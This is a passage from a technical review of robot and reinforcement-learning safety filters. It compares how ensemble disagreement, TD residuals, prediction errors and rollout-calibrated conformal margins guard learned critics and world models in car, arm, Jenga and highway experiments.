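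The costs in the main experiments came from the environments, which makes them better evidence than the critic's safety scores. After the first few episodes, the filtered policy's average cost was no higher than the unfiltered policy's in any of the five environments. In the grid world, the mean cost per episode fell from 1.66 to 0.87 while the return rose. In HalfCheetah, the cost fell by 81%, but the return fell by 39%. These results support the filter as a whole, but showing how much the disagreement contributed would require comparing a filter that uses the highest prediction with one that uses the mean.

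The training targets use the higher value from two randomly drawn critics, so the four critics lack the independent training that Ghasemipour and colleagues recommend. Kwon and colleagues call the use of the highest critic value a heuristic and do not claim that the filter guarantees safety in operation.

### Rescaling the spread with conformal prediction

A standard deviation of 0.07 may be large for one critic and small for another, depending on the scale of its scores. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, uses conformal prediction to put the spread on a common scale. The method, for offline reinforcement learning, trains several value networks and computes the absolute TD residual of their mean on held-out steps. It takes a high quantile q of these residuals and defines the uncertainty in state s as

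u(s) = (standard deviation of the value networks at s) / q

Where u is above 1, UNIQ makes its value estimates more conservative, and where u is below 1, it relaxes them.

UNIQ does not calibrate the spread against observed value errors, so its coverage guarantee applies to the next residual, not to the spread or the value error. Upadhyay acknowledges that q is a single scale factor for the whole environment and gives no guarantee for individual states. If q were 0.1 in the five-critic example, u would be 0.07/0.1 = 0.7, and UNIQ would treat the state as well covered by the data despite a value error of 3.0.

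Dividing by the residual also has the strange effect of making UNIQ less cautious when the networks fit the data badly, because large residuals make q large and u small. Upadhyay observes this early in training, when u is far below 1 in most states and the adaptive mechanism is practically inactive.

Upadhyay judged the method by the performance of the policies. Over nine standard tasks, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL, the method it builds on. A smaller test on four tasks, with one random seed, varied the ensemble:

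| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method, three networks per ensemble | 59.4 |
| Spread not rescaled | 45.2 |
| Five networks per ensemble | 47.2 |
| One network, so no spread | 59.1 |

Rescaling the ensemble's spread clearly mattered. But a single network has a standard deviation of zero, so u is always zero and the method is equally cautious in every state. That version scored almost the same as the full method. One seed is too few to rule out a small benefit from disagreement between networks, but most of the gain from rescaling seems to come from stopping the raw spread from making the policy too cautious.

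## A robot filter that treats ensemble disagreement as danger

UNISafe, a filter that Seo and colleagues built for robots controlled from camera images, keeps a small constant margin and instead uses ensemble disagreement when training the critic. The ensemble consists of networks that predict the next latent state, not several critics. If the networks disagree too much on a predicted step, that step counts as a failure, just as a collision does. The critic then learns to give low scores to states that lead to such steps.

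### How a dangerous action can look safe

UNISafe's critic trains on imagined rollouts. The world model starts from a recorded state and predicts the next latent state from an action, then repeats this from its own prediction for up to 20 steps with a simulated car and 30 with a robot arm. No camera images correct the predictions along the way. A classifier trained on labelled recordings determines which predicted states count as failures.

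In an example from Seo and colleagues, a car must avoid a round region and a rectangular one, but the recordings contain no drive into the rectangle. When the world model has to predict such a drive, it wrongly predicts that the car "teleports" out of the rectangle to a safe place. The classifier correctly labels that place as safe, so the critic learns that driving into the rectangle does no harm.

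Checking whether each predicted state looks familiar would not catch this error, because the car ends up in a familiar place. The combination of state and action that supposedly took it there is unfamiliar, so UNISafe measures disagreement about the whole transition.

### Separating disagreement from noise

Once the world model is trained, Seo and colleagues freeze it and use it to encode the recordings into latent states. They then train ten networks for the car and five for the arm to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each network outputs a normal distribution whose mean is the predicted next state and whose variance is the estimated noise.

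Freezing the world model gives the networks a fixed target, because latent states keep changing while a world model trains. But the networks can only learn from information the encoder kept, so if the latent states leave out an obstacle, all ten networks can agree on a prediction that omits it. Seo and colleagues also acknowledge that a separate ensemble may not capture the world model's own uncertainty.

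They measure disagreement with the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

H is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. UNISafe uses the version H = −log ∫ p(z)² dz, which gives an exact formula for u when the predictions are normal distributions. Noise that every network predicts raises both terms and largely cancels, while disagreement about the mean raises only the first term.

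For two networks that predict a single number with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, the formula becomes

u = −log( (1 + e^(−d²/4σ²)) / 2 )

If the means agree, u is zero no matter how noisy the outcome is. If the means are 1 apart, u is 0.68 for σ = 0.25 but only 0.12 for σ = 1, because the wider distributions mostly overlap.

### Adding uncertain states to the failure set

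UNISafe replaces the distance to failure, l, of every predicted state with

l̃ = min{ l, κ·(ε − u) }

where ε is the disagreement threshold and κ is a positive constant. Suppose the classifier gives a state l = 0.8, and that ε = 1.0 and κ = 1. If u is 0.1, l̃ stays at 0.8. If u is 1.3, l̃ is −0.3, and the state joins the failure set although the classifier considers it safe.

The critic and the backup policy then train on l̃ with the usual discounted safety backup. A state gets a negative score if every action eventually leads to a collision or to a step with too much disagreement. The filter can therefore intervene several steps before the robot reaches unfamiliar states, whereas a simple alarm on u would go off only when the robot reached the edge of them.

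In use, the backup policy takes over if the ensemble's disagreement about the proposed action exceeds ε or the next state's score is at or below the fixed margin. Seo and colleagues describe another version that stops the robot and calls for a person if disagreement about the backup's action also exceeds ε. The backup policy learned from the same world model, so it may be unreliable in the same places.

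### What the conformal threshold guarantees

Seo and colleagues choose ε with split conformal prediction, using whole runs because the steps within a run are not exchangeable. The procedure for the car is as follows.

1. Set aside 500 runs from the same source as the training data.
2. Compute u at every step of each run.
3. For each run, take the value of u that 95% of its steps do not exceed.
4. Sort these 500 values and use the ⌈0.95 × 501⌉ = 476th smallest as ε.

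A new run from the same source then has at least a 95% chance that at most 5% of its steps exceed ε. The arm experiments used fewer runs, with 100 in simulation at the same percentages and 30 on the real robot, where the 95% probability dropped to 90%.

All the calibration runs are familiar, so the guarantee limits false alarms but not how many unfamiliar or badly predicted steps the filter misses. In the invented counts below, two ensembles flag the same share of familiar steps.

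| Steps (invented counts) | Total | Flagged by ensemble A | Flagged by ensemble B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, predicted well | 950 | 38 | 40 |
| Familiar, predicted badly | 50 | 2 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 90 | 5 |

Both ensembles flag 4% of the 1,000 familiar steps. Ensemble A flags 90% of the unfamiliar steps and ensemble B flags only 5%, but the calibration data can't be used to tell them apart. Even ensemble A misses 48 of the 50 familiar steps with bad predictions.

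A stronger guarantee against false alarms makes the filter less safe because it requires a higher threshold, ε. Seo and colleagues found that requiring every step of a familiar run to stay below ε let too many unfamiliar steps through, so they allow 5% of steps to exceed it. In one car test, raising ε by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states that the critic rated as safe from 5% to 56%, even though the false-alarm guarantee still held.

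Calibrating on dangerous actions instead would limit how many of them the filter accepts. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this on a simulated ball in a maze with a randomly placed block. They set a trained hazard classifier's threshold to accept at most 2% of hazardous actions on average. With the world model's own latent states, the filter accepted 1.8% of all hazardous actions but 15.3% of those made hazardous by the block, whose position the latent states did not retain. It also refused 30% of safe actions. This calibration needs labelled hazards like the ones the robot will meet, so it can't replace UNISafe's threshold for hazards that nobody has recorded.

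### The car and block experiments

For the car, Seo and colleagues checked the critic against the true safety value, computed on a grid. They first trained UNISafe on 1,000 drives that never entered the failure region, and it correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When its backup policy drove from random starting states, 97% of the runs were safe.

A second test used a round obstacle, 1,000 expert drives that avoided danger, and 50 random drives. Adding the disagreement term cut the share of unsafe states that the critic rated as safe from 30% to 5%. It also raised the share of safe runs from 63% to 82% across 181 difficult starting states, in which the car pointed towards the obstacle. Across all of the roughly 10,000 starting states, the share of safe runs fell from 98% to 97%.

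The benefit depended on how little the recordings covered. Seo and colleagues varied the number of random drives and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states.

| Random drives added | Without disagreement | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Driving away beyond the edge of the scene was safe but unfamiliar, so UNISafe would have penalised it. Seo and colleagues switched off the penalty there using the car's true position, which a real robot might not have.

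In the next experiment, a simulated arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The training data were 3,000 safe and unsafe runs. One nominal policy was trained by reinforcement learning, and the other imitated safe runs. A harder version of the task changed the blocks' size, weight and friction. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that failed, then the percentage that ended without success or failure.

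| Nominal policy and blocks | No filter | Filter without disagreement | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, normal | 41 / 1 | 30 / 1 | 20 / 8 |
| Imitation, normal | 44 / 4 | 51 / 7 | 15 / 28 |
| Reinforcement learning, harder | 52 / 0 | 49 / 0 | 22 / 14 |
| Imitation, harder | 58 / 25 | 62 / 20 | 31 / 31 |

In all four settings, UNISafe had the fewest failures observed in the simulator and the most successes. But it intervened much more often. In the first setting, it overrode 38% of the steps, compared with 7% for the filter without disagreement. Both filters used a margin of 0.1, so some of the improvement may come from general caution that a larger margin would also have provided.

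Separating disagreement from noise mainly helped the arm finish its task. When Seo and colleagues replaced the divergence with the plain variance of the networks' predictions, failures in the first setting fell slightly to 18%, but unfinished runs rose from 8% to 28%. The filter overrode about half of all steps.

### The Jenga experiment

In the hardware test, a robot arm played Jenga, pulling a block from a tower and placing it on top. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 720 runs: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 with no contact with the tower. They then took the commands from 50 recorded runs in which the tower had collapsed and replayed them through each filter.

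The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with the filter that ignored disagreement. Seo and colleagues had raised the second filter's margin to 0.2, four times UNISafe's, because its scores were too high. It still intervened less than half as often as UNISafe, and it chose uncertain actions when it did. This is strong evidence that UNISafe can prevent collapses, at least with the block arrangement it was trained on. Since every replay came from a failed run, the test does not measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a successful one.

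### Drift towards familiar states

UNISafe relies on disagreement rising when the world model's predictions go wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested this assumption on recurrent state-space models, the type of world model UNISafe uses. They trained models on four simulated control tasks (a pole on a cart, a running cheetah, a hopper and a walker), with five runs per task. For each model, they trained five networks to predict the next latent state and measured the networks' disagreement with a closely related divergence.

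To measure the true error, they added a decoder that converts latent states into body positions. They ran the model for 50 steps without new pictures, then carried out the same actions in the simulator. The error was the average absolute difference between the two sets of positions. They used 500 samples per time step for each kind of starting state, familiar or unfamiliar.

The position error kept growing from both familiar and unfamiliar starts, but the ensemble's disagreement did not. It stayed low and steady from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it began high but quickly fell to the same level. Plots of the latent states suggest that it fell because the imagined rollouts moved towards regions that the training data covered well, where the networks agree. By contrast, an ensemble that predicted physical states directly made unstable predictions from unfamiliar starts.

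The growing error must come mostly from chaining predictions together, because one-step predictions made with the same decoder stayed accurate from familiar starts when the state was updated with real pictures. The decoder was imperfect, so it could have caused some of the error.

Berger and colleagues also found that imagined rollouts systematically overestimated rewards, probably because the agent performed well in the familiar regions. They did not test a safety critic, but a similar bias seems likely when most recordings are safe, as with UNISafe's expert car drives. The imagined car would drift towards safe states, so the critic's scores would be too high.

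UNISafe's disagreement term can still be useful despite this drift. Berger and colleagues accept that disagreement can show whether a single transition is reliable, and the high initial disagreement from unfamiliar starting states supports this. UNISafe's check on the proposed action covers a single transition, because the filter starts from a state updated with the latest image.

The critic's training is more exposed to drift, but it is partly protected because the safety value depends on the worst moment of a rollout. Suppose ε is 1.0 and u takes the values 0.4, 1.3, 0.5 and 0.3 over four imagined steps. The second step counts as a failure, and the later fall in disagreement does not cancel it. If the values are 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 instead, no step counts as a failure, even if small errors have added up to put the predicted car a metre from its true position. The model can also mispredict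 a familiar transition, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge. *When World Models Lie* later found that UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold until a car on a slippery patch crashed.

Evidence from other types of world model is mixed. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, studied five predictors built on a pretrained image model. Disagreement among them had a rank correlation of 0.68 with prediction error when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.03 when they were random. Predictions again moved towards the training data, but the full pattern Vakalis had specified in advance did not appear. In two other families of world model, tested across familiar and unfamiliar conditions, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.42.

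## Residuals, disagreement and observed prediction error compared on the same robots

In *When World Models Lie*, John Cao and Somil Bansal built a safety filter that checks a world model's prediction against the image that follows. Neither TD residuals nor ensemble disagreement makes this check. They compared their filter with ACoFi, which sizes its margin from TD residuals, and with UNISafe, which counts steps with high ensemble disagreement as failures. They also tested LatentSafe, which has a fixed margin and no measure of its own errors.

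### From prediction error to a lower score

At every step, the world model predicts the next latent state, ẑ, from the current one and the robot's command. When the next picture arrives, the encoder combines it with the prediction to infer the latent state z. The prediction error is the distance between the two:

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

Adaptive conformal inference turns the past errors into a radius q, with the same settings as in ACoFi (α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05). The filter then predicts where the nominal policy's next command would lead and looks for the lowest safety value near that prediction:

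V̄ = min of V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ min{ q, q_max }

The nominal policy acts if V̄ is above a small constant δ. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

The size of the margin depends on the critic as well as on the radius. If the critic's score falls by 0.3 per unit of latent distance, a radius of 0.5 lowers the score by 0.15 and a radius of 2 lowers it by 0.6. If all the nearby states have the same score, the radius makes no difference. That is useful on open ground, where a bad prediction doesn't have to cause an intervention. But a critic that gave 1.0 to every state, as in the earlier example, would still let the car hit the obstacle, however large the prediction errors were. The search for the lowest score in the region may also miss it, because it uses gradient descent.

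The cap q_max keeps the search away from latent states that correspond to no physical situation. Cao and Bansal set it from the errors in whole calibration runs, much as UNISafe sets its disagreement threshold. Until there are enough errors to compute q, the radius equals the cap, so the filter starts at its most cautious. But the calibration runs come from ordinary conditions, so if a shift makes the errors larger than usual, the cap can hold the radius below them.

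### What the coverage theorem bounds

An error larger than the radius must exceed q, q_max or both. Adaptive conformal inference limits how often it exceeds q, and the calibration runs limit how often it exceeds q_max. Adding the two limits gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − α_cal,

share of steps outside the radius ≤ α + α_run + ( max{α, 1 − α} + λ ) / (λT)

where α_run is the share of steps in a calibration run that may exceed the cap.

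On the real robot, α was 0.2 and both α_run and α_cal were 0.25. For a run of 150 steps, which takes ten seconds on that robot, the right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.56. The theorem therefore allows the error to exceed the radius on up to 56% of the steps, and this limit holds with only 75% probability.

If the error stays within the radius and the search found the true minimum, the critic's score for the next state is at least V̄. Like ACoFi's theorem, this guarantee bounds the critic's score, not the distance to a collision.

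The theorem also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. A slippery road or a delayed camera breaks that assumption, so the theorem does not apply to the shifts that the filter is meant to handle. Under these shifts, the limit from adaptive conformal inference still holds, but only for the uncapped radius. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter can also break exchangeability if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions. They also acknowledge that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

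### The slippery car

Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 drives at constant speed. In the test, the car entered a slippery zone at step 10 and its speed rose by half.

| Signal | Behaviour after step 10 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ACoFi's residual score | zero for several steps | collision |
| UNISafe's disagreement | below its threshold until impact | collision |
| Prediction error | sharp rise on entering the zone | early intervention, no collision |

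LatentSafe's car also crashed. Unlike in ACoFi's original tests, the change of speed was always in the same direction.

The residual failed because the critic had learned from imagined drives at normal speed. A car with a fixed maximum turn rate needs a wider circle when it goes faster. For the car that Seo and colleagues used, the circle's radius is 0.8 metres at normal speed and 1.2 metres in the slippery zone. The critic gives a positive score wherever a turn with a 0.8-metre radius would avoid the obstacle. It scores the next picture on the same assumption, so comparing the two scores to get the residual may not reveal the mistake. In the test, the target was at least as high as the critic's score for several steps, which made the residual zero or negative. ACoFi sets negative residuals to zero, so its margin did not grow.

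Disagreement stayed low because the ensemble's only inputs are the latent state and the command. The car's position, heading and steering command were all familiar, so the networks all predicted the next state they had learned for those inputs. Cao and Bansal mapped the disagreement over positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between the slippery zone and the rest of the scene. Seo and colleagues had explicitly assumed that no unknown disturbances would appear during operation, so this test is outside the conditions they designed UNISafe for.

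The prediction error rose because each new picture showed the car further along than the model had predicted. The radius can respond quickly, especially early in a run. Suppose the first ten errors are all 0.1 and every error in the slippery zone is 1.0. The ten hits raise α(t) to 0.30. The first slippery step lowers it to 0.26 and leaves q at 0.1. The second lowers it to 0.22, and q jumps to 1.0. If the car had driven 1,000 ordinary steps first and α(t) stood at 0.2, the radius would take five steps to reach the cap after the same jump in errors.

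However, the prediction error still covers only one step. At 20 steps per second, the car in the turning example would land 2.5 centimetres beyond its predicted position at each step but would need 40 centimetres more room to turn away from a wall, so a margin equivalent to 2.5 centimetres would be too small. The filter avoided the collision because its search reached latent states with sufficiently low scores. Latent distance has no fixed relation to metres, so the same method could give too small a margin elsewhere. Cao and Bansal present the car as an illustration and do not give collision rates over many starting states.

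### The simulated arm

In the second simulation, a Franka robot arm had to pick up a globe and place it on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The training data were 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which failed. The nominal policy learned to imitate 600 simulated runs. All the filters used δ = 0.15. Because the simulator determined whether the vase had fallen, the results are better evidence about safety than ACoFi's original tables, which relied on the critic's own scores.

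In the first test, which involved only the world model's ordinary errors, the prediction-error filter had the fewest failures and completed about as many tasks as the other methods. Cao and Bansal then created two kinds of mismatch, either changing the world model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.2 or 0.05 seconds, or giving it images that were two or four steps old.

Under these shifts, UNISafe had the fewest failures. The prediction-error filter completed the most tasks and failed much less often than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe left many episodes unfinished because its disagreement repeatedly crossed the threshold. Each time, the backup policy took over, and in some runs the arm stalled in unfamiliar states and could not recover.

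Cao and Bansal suggest that the cause is the task's complexity, with more varied contacts and a larger range of actions than the car has. The nominal policy may also matter. They attribute their own filter's unfinished episodes to that policy, because it had not learned to resume after an intervention.

They also argue that an unfinished episode is less serious than a failure, since the robot remains intact and can try again. By that standard, UNISafe was the safest filter under the simulated shifts, although a robot that often stalls is of limited use.

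Two features of the comparison favour the prediction-error filter. Changing the time step and delaying the pictures both create prediction errors by design, and this filter measures those errors. The comparison also includes neither a version of this filter with a constant radius nor a LatentSafe filter with a larger fixed margin, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from adapting to errors and how much from being more cautious throughout.

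Cao and Bansal also implemented the competing filters themselves. The original ACoFi used measured distances to obstacles, but their version used a classifier trained on the recordings instead, so it lost its main source of information from outside the learned model. This probably made little difference to the slippery car while the obstacle was still ahead, but its effect on the arm is harder to judge.

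### The 480 hardware runs

On a real Franka arm, the task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 350 successful and 150 failed remotely controlled runs. They then replayed recorded commands through the four filters under three conditions, with 20 failed and 20 successful runs per filter in each condition. A filter rescued a failed run if the tomato no longer landed outside the bin.

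In familiar conditions, all four filters rescued many failed runs. When the recorded commands jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the prediction-error filter and UNISafe rescued many runs, while LatentSafe and ACoFi rescued few. UNISafe did well because the sudden movement was an unfamiliar command, which the ensemble could detect before the arm moved, unlike the slippery car's extra speed.

In the last condition, the pictures were ten steps (two-thirds of a second) old. The prediction-error filter still rescued many runs, twice as many as the best of the other filters. An old picture looks familiar, so the networks' outputs agreed, and ACoFi's residual score also stayed low. The prediction error was high because the model applied the current command to an old state, while the next picture showed the effect of an earlier command.

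This way of detecting a delay depends on the commands changing. If the arm moves steadily by 1 centimetre per step, each delayed picture shows it 1 centimetre further on, as the model predicted. The error is then zero, even though the arm is 10 centimetres ahead of its position in the picture. In the example run from the experiment, the error was high throughout but rose most sharply near the end, when the dustpan tilted downwards and the commands no longer matched the delayed pictures.

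The replays are open-loop, so the recorded commands do not change when the filter intervenes. A person or a working policy would react, perhaps by trying again or by pushing the robot back towards danger. Cao and Bansal point out that open-loop replays also keep UNISafe from stalling as it did in simulation. Counting only rescues favours filters that intervene often, because the tomato cannot miss the bin if the arm never throws it. The replays of successful runs test for this by counting how many still succeed, but the written discussion covers only the rescues. With 20 replays per filter and condition, a difference of two or three rescues could easily be due to chance.

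The prediction-error filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the others. This was fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second but would be too slow at 30 times a second.

### When the encoder leaves out the danger

The prediction error relies on a real picture, but the world model's own encoder infers the latent state from that picture. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) gives some support for using this latent state. In its experiments, a small network tried to detect from the latent state whether an obstacle was present. Its AUC, the probability that a random case with an obstacle gets a higher score than a random case without one, was 0.85 for states updated with pictures and fell to 0.71 after 15 imagined steps. Part of that fall may have occurred because the network was trained only on states updated with pictures. Disagreement among five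 networks had an AUC of only 0.52 at the first imagined step and 0.51 at the fifteenth, about the same as guessing.

An encoder can also discard a visible obstacle. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, the two scenes in each of 600 pairs differed only in the position of a block, which made the same command safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The world model's latent states for the two scenes were typically about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as those for dangerous scenes from different pairs, and the filter distinguished none of the 600 pairs. A prediction-error filter with this encoder would have the same problem, since moving the block would hardly change z.

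Training a separate encoder on safety labels largely solved the problem. The resulting filter distinguished 86% of the pairs and refused 16% of safe actions, while the original refused 30%. Adding the labels to the world model's own training helped much less, and that filter distinguished 10% of the pairs. The Dreamer models that Cao and Bansal used also learn to reconstruct pictures, so they may retain more of the scene than this world model did.

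*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves that an omission of this kind can be impossible to detect from latent states and commands. In one example, a pole is balanced on a cart, and the encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity but discards the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole's motion does not depend on either discarded quantity. Two runs with the same initial pole angle therefore produce identical latent states, commands and prediction errors, but the carts leave opposite ends of the track, one after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8 seconds.

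They also trained 30 pairs of encoders for the same system. One encoder in each pair had an additional training objective, which was to keep the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. The safety measure was 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its edge. Among states that the ordinary encoders could barely distinguish, safety varied by an estimated 0.80 in the median case, compared with 0.03 for the encoders with the additional objective. Prediction error did not reveal this difference. The ordinary encoders appeared, if anything, slightly more accurate, with an average error of 0.96 compared with 1.29 for the others.

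## Highway overtaking with margins calibrated on rollouts

Whether a cart rolls off the end of its track does not depend on the latent states that a model assigns to it. Running the backup policy and recording how close it comes to failure can therefore expose errors that do not show up in residuals, disagreement or prediction errors. However, this requires running the policy, often from states where it will fail.

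### Lin and Bansal's correction

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, worked with critics from DeepReach, a method that fits a neural network to the differential equation for the safety value. Such a critic also defines a backup policy, which always picks the control that raises the score fastest. If the critic calls a state safe but this policy fails from there, the score was too high to rely on. The correction is

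δ = the highest score of any state from which the backup policy fails

By definition, every state that scores above δ is safe under this policy. Nobody can run the policy from every state, so Lin and Bansal estimate δ by sampling.

1. Draw N random states that score above the current δ. The first batch can contain any state.
2. Run the backup policy from each one.
3. If any run fails, raise δ to the highest score among the failed starts and draw a new batch.
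4. Stop when a whole batch passes.

Calibrating the margin on rollouts handles the two cases where the TD residual failed. A critic that is 1.0 too high everywhere has a residual of only 0.02 while the danger is still ahead, but its δ is 1.0, the full error. For a critic that gives 1.0 to every state, δ is also 1.0, and since no state scores above δ, none is approved.

The batch size depends on ε, the share of approved states that may still be unsafe, and β, the probability that an unlucky sample makes the guarantee false:

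N ≥ (2/ε) × ( ln(1/β) + 1 )

With ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N is 75,683. In practice the search ended after three or four batches.

Lin and Bansal first tried the correction on a car that must avoid a circle, using a critic whose training they had deliberately cut short. The correction was 0.37. For a fully trained critic it was −0.0016, which means that the critic was slightly too cautious. They then tested a million new states from each approved region, and the backup policy failed from about 3 states for the undertrained critic and 32 for the fully trained one. In a problem with nine state variables, where three cars must avoid one another, the correction removed 26% of the states that the critic had classified as safe.

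A single δ for all states can be larger than many of them need. The undertrained critic made its worst errors around one heading, but the same correction applied to every heading. When Lin and Bansal used a second network to sort states into ten groups by predicted outcome and corrected each group separately, the approved region grew by 35%.

The 2022 method also requires a batch with no failures, so one odd failure can rule out a large region. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) instead allows some failures and weakens the guarantee accordingly. For the three cars, lowering the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the approved region from 56% to 81% of the state space. The paper also proves that the calculation is equivalent to split conformal prediction.

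Bansal also co-wrote two later studies that use the correction. Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, used three million rollouts to shift a learned safety function for three cars. The function had wrongly predicted safety in 0.8% to 2.2% of test runs with their filter. The shift eliminated those errors, but the share of runs in which the function wrongly predicted danger rose from zero to between 7% and 16%. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, required 99.9% safety for a simulated race car. After the correction, a critic trained only on the differential equation had no approved states left, while one that also learned from approximate solutions kept 76% of the state space, with a margin of 0.12.

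### A margin from measured overestimates

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, by Ihab Tabbara, Yuxuan Yang and Hussein Sibai (2025), uses rollouts to decide when a filter should switch from the nominal policy to the backup. They first recorded runs with a filter that switched at a score of zero. From each run they drew one state at random and discarded the rest, because neighbouring states depend on each other. They then ran the backup policy from that state for up to 200 steps and computed the value it achieved, working backwards from the end:

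V*(sₜ) = (1 − γ)·l(sₜ) + γ·min{ l(sₜ), V*(sₜ₊₁) }

nonconformity score = max{ V(s) − V*(s), 0 }

V is the critic's score for a state, l is the measured distance to failure, and V* is the achieved value. Split conformal prediction turns the nonconformity scores into a margin q. The nominal policy acts if the critic's score for the predicted next state exceeds q.

Huriot and colleagues' target in ACoFi has the same form, but with the critic's own score for the next state in place of V*(sₜ₊₁). It therefore uses one observed step and depends on the critic for everything after that. A target calculated from a rollout that ends in a crash doesn't depend on the critic, because the calculation starts from the distance measured at the crash.

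If the run reaches the 200-step horizon without a crash, however, the calculation starts from the critic's score for the last state. This matters when the danger lies beyond the horizon. That score has a weight of up to γ²⁰⁰, which is 0.018 for γ = 0.98 but 0.82 for γ = 0.999. A critic that scores every state 1.0 too high could therefore get a nonconformity score of 0.98 at the lower γ and only 0.18 at the higher. For tasks without a fixed end, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai recommend a horizon long enough to make the last score's contribution negligible.

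Discounting causes a further problem, even in runs that end in a crash. V* has the same discount as the critic's training target, so it can also be positive shortly before an unavoidable collision. Even a margin that perfectly corrects the critic towards V* could therefore let the nominal policy act in a state from which the backup crashes. Lin and Bansal avoid this by using the smallest undiscounted distance in the run.

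The two methods also include different errors. Suppose a critic gives 8.0 to a state on empty road where the backup achieves 5.0, and 0.6 to a state where the backup crashes and scores −0.2. The overestimates are 3.0 and 0.8. Lin and Bansal's correction excludes the first, which is harmless, and sets the margin at 0.6. A quantile of overestimates includes both, so large errors on open road can make the filter unnecessarily cautious near other vehicles.

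The resulting guarantee applies to one state at a time. With α = 0.06, the backup achieves at least the critic's score minus q from 94% of states like those in the calibration set. We can conclude little from this about a whole 200-step run. The new margin also changes which states the car visits, so they may no longer resemble the calibration set.

### Five critics on the highway

In the test, a simulated car had to overtake a vehicle ahead while avoiding an oncoming one. The nominal policy kept to the middle of the road at a steady speed and ignored both. A run succeeded if the car reached the end of the road within 200 steps without hitting a vehicle or leaving the road. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai trained five critics, each with its own backup policy, changing only the random starting weights. They calibrated the critics with 10,000 states at α = 0.06 and tested each filter in 50 runs.

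| Filter | Margin q | Violations | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 1.61 | 8% | 92% |
| Critic 2 | 2.37 | 22% | 78% |
| Critic 3 | 0.87 | 2% | 98% |
| Critic 4 | 1.04 | 4% | 96% |
| Critic 5 | 1.16 | 6% | 94% |
| All five, backup chosen anew at every step | – | 4% | 96% |
| All five, one backup per intervention | – | 6% | 94% |
| Nominal policy alone | – | 46% | 54% |

The distance function multiplies real distances by ten, so critic 2's margin of 2.37 corresponds to about 0.24 units on a road 2 units wide. The violations are collisions and road departures in the simulator, not low scores from a critic.

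Every filter did better than the nominal policy alone, but the filters with larger margins had more violations. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai attribute critic 2's result to early switching. Critic 2's backup policy was trained mainly on states where the nominal policy was about to enter danger. With a margin of 2.37, it took over much sooner, in states that were rare in its training, and may have steered badly there.

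A simpler explanation is that critic 2 and its backup policy were worse to begin with. The margin measures how far the critic's scores exceed what its own backup achieves, so a poor pair gets a large margin, which makes its poor backup take over earlier. This would also explain the other four critics, since ranking all five by margin (3, 4, 5, 1, 2) gives the same order as ranking them by violation rate. If margin and violation rate were unrelated, the two orders would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching.

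Both explanations may be partly right. If early switching is the cause, critic 2 should do better with a smaller margin, and critic 3 should do worse with critic 2's margin. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai varied α, which changes the margin, and found that violations did not fall steadily as the filters became more cautious. That fits their explanation, but they point out that 50 runs are few.

Fifty runs per critic are enough to separate the best critic from the worst. Critic 3 failed once, which gives a 95% interval for its true failure rate of 0.05% to 10.6%. Critic 2 failed 11 times, which gives an interval of 11.5% to 36%. The other three failed two to four times, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

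The calibration is far more precise. With 10,000 states, the standard deviation of the coverage is about a quarter of a percentage point. So the spread in q, from 0.87 to 2.37, reflects real differences between critics that varied only in their starting weights. A fixed margin tuned on critic 3 would have been much too small for critic 2.

### Combining the critics

The ensemble filter subtracts each critic's own margin from its score and takes the highest result, rather than using the spread of the scores. If that result is above zero, the nominal policy acts. Otherwise the car follows the backup policy of the critic with the highest result. One version of the filter chooses the backup again at every step, and the other keeps the same backup until the intervention ends.

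This rule is optimistic because one favourable critic out of five is enough to let the nominal policy act. Each critic's lower bound may be wrong for 6% of states, so the highest of the five bounds could be wrong for up to 30%. Picking the highest bound favours overestimates, as does picking the action with the best score.

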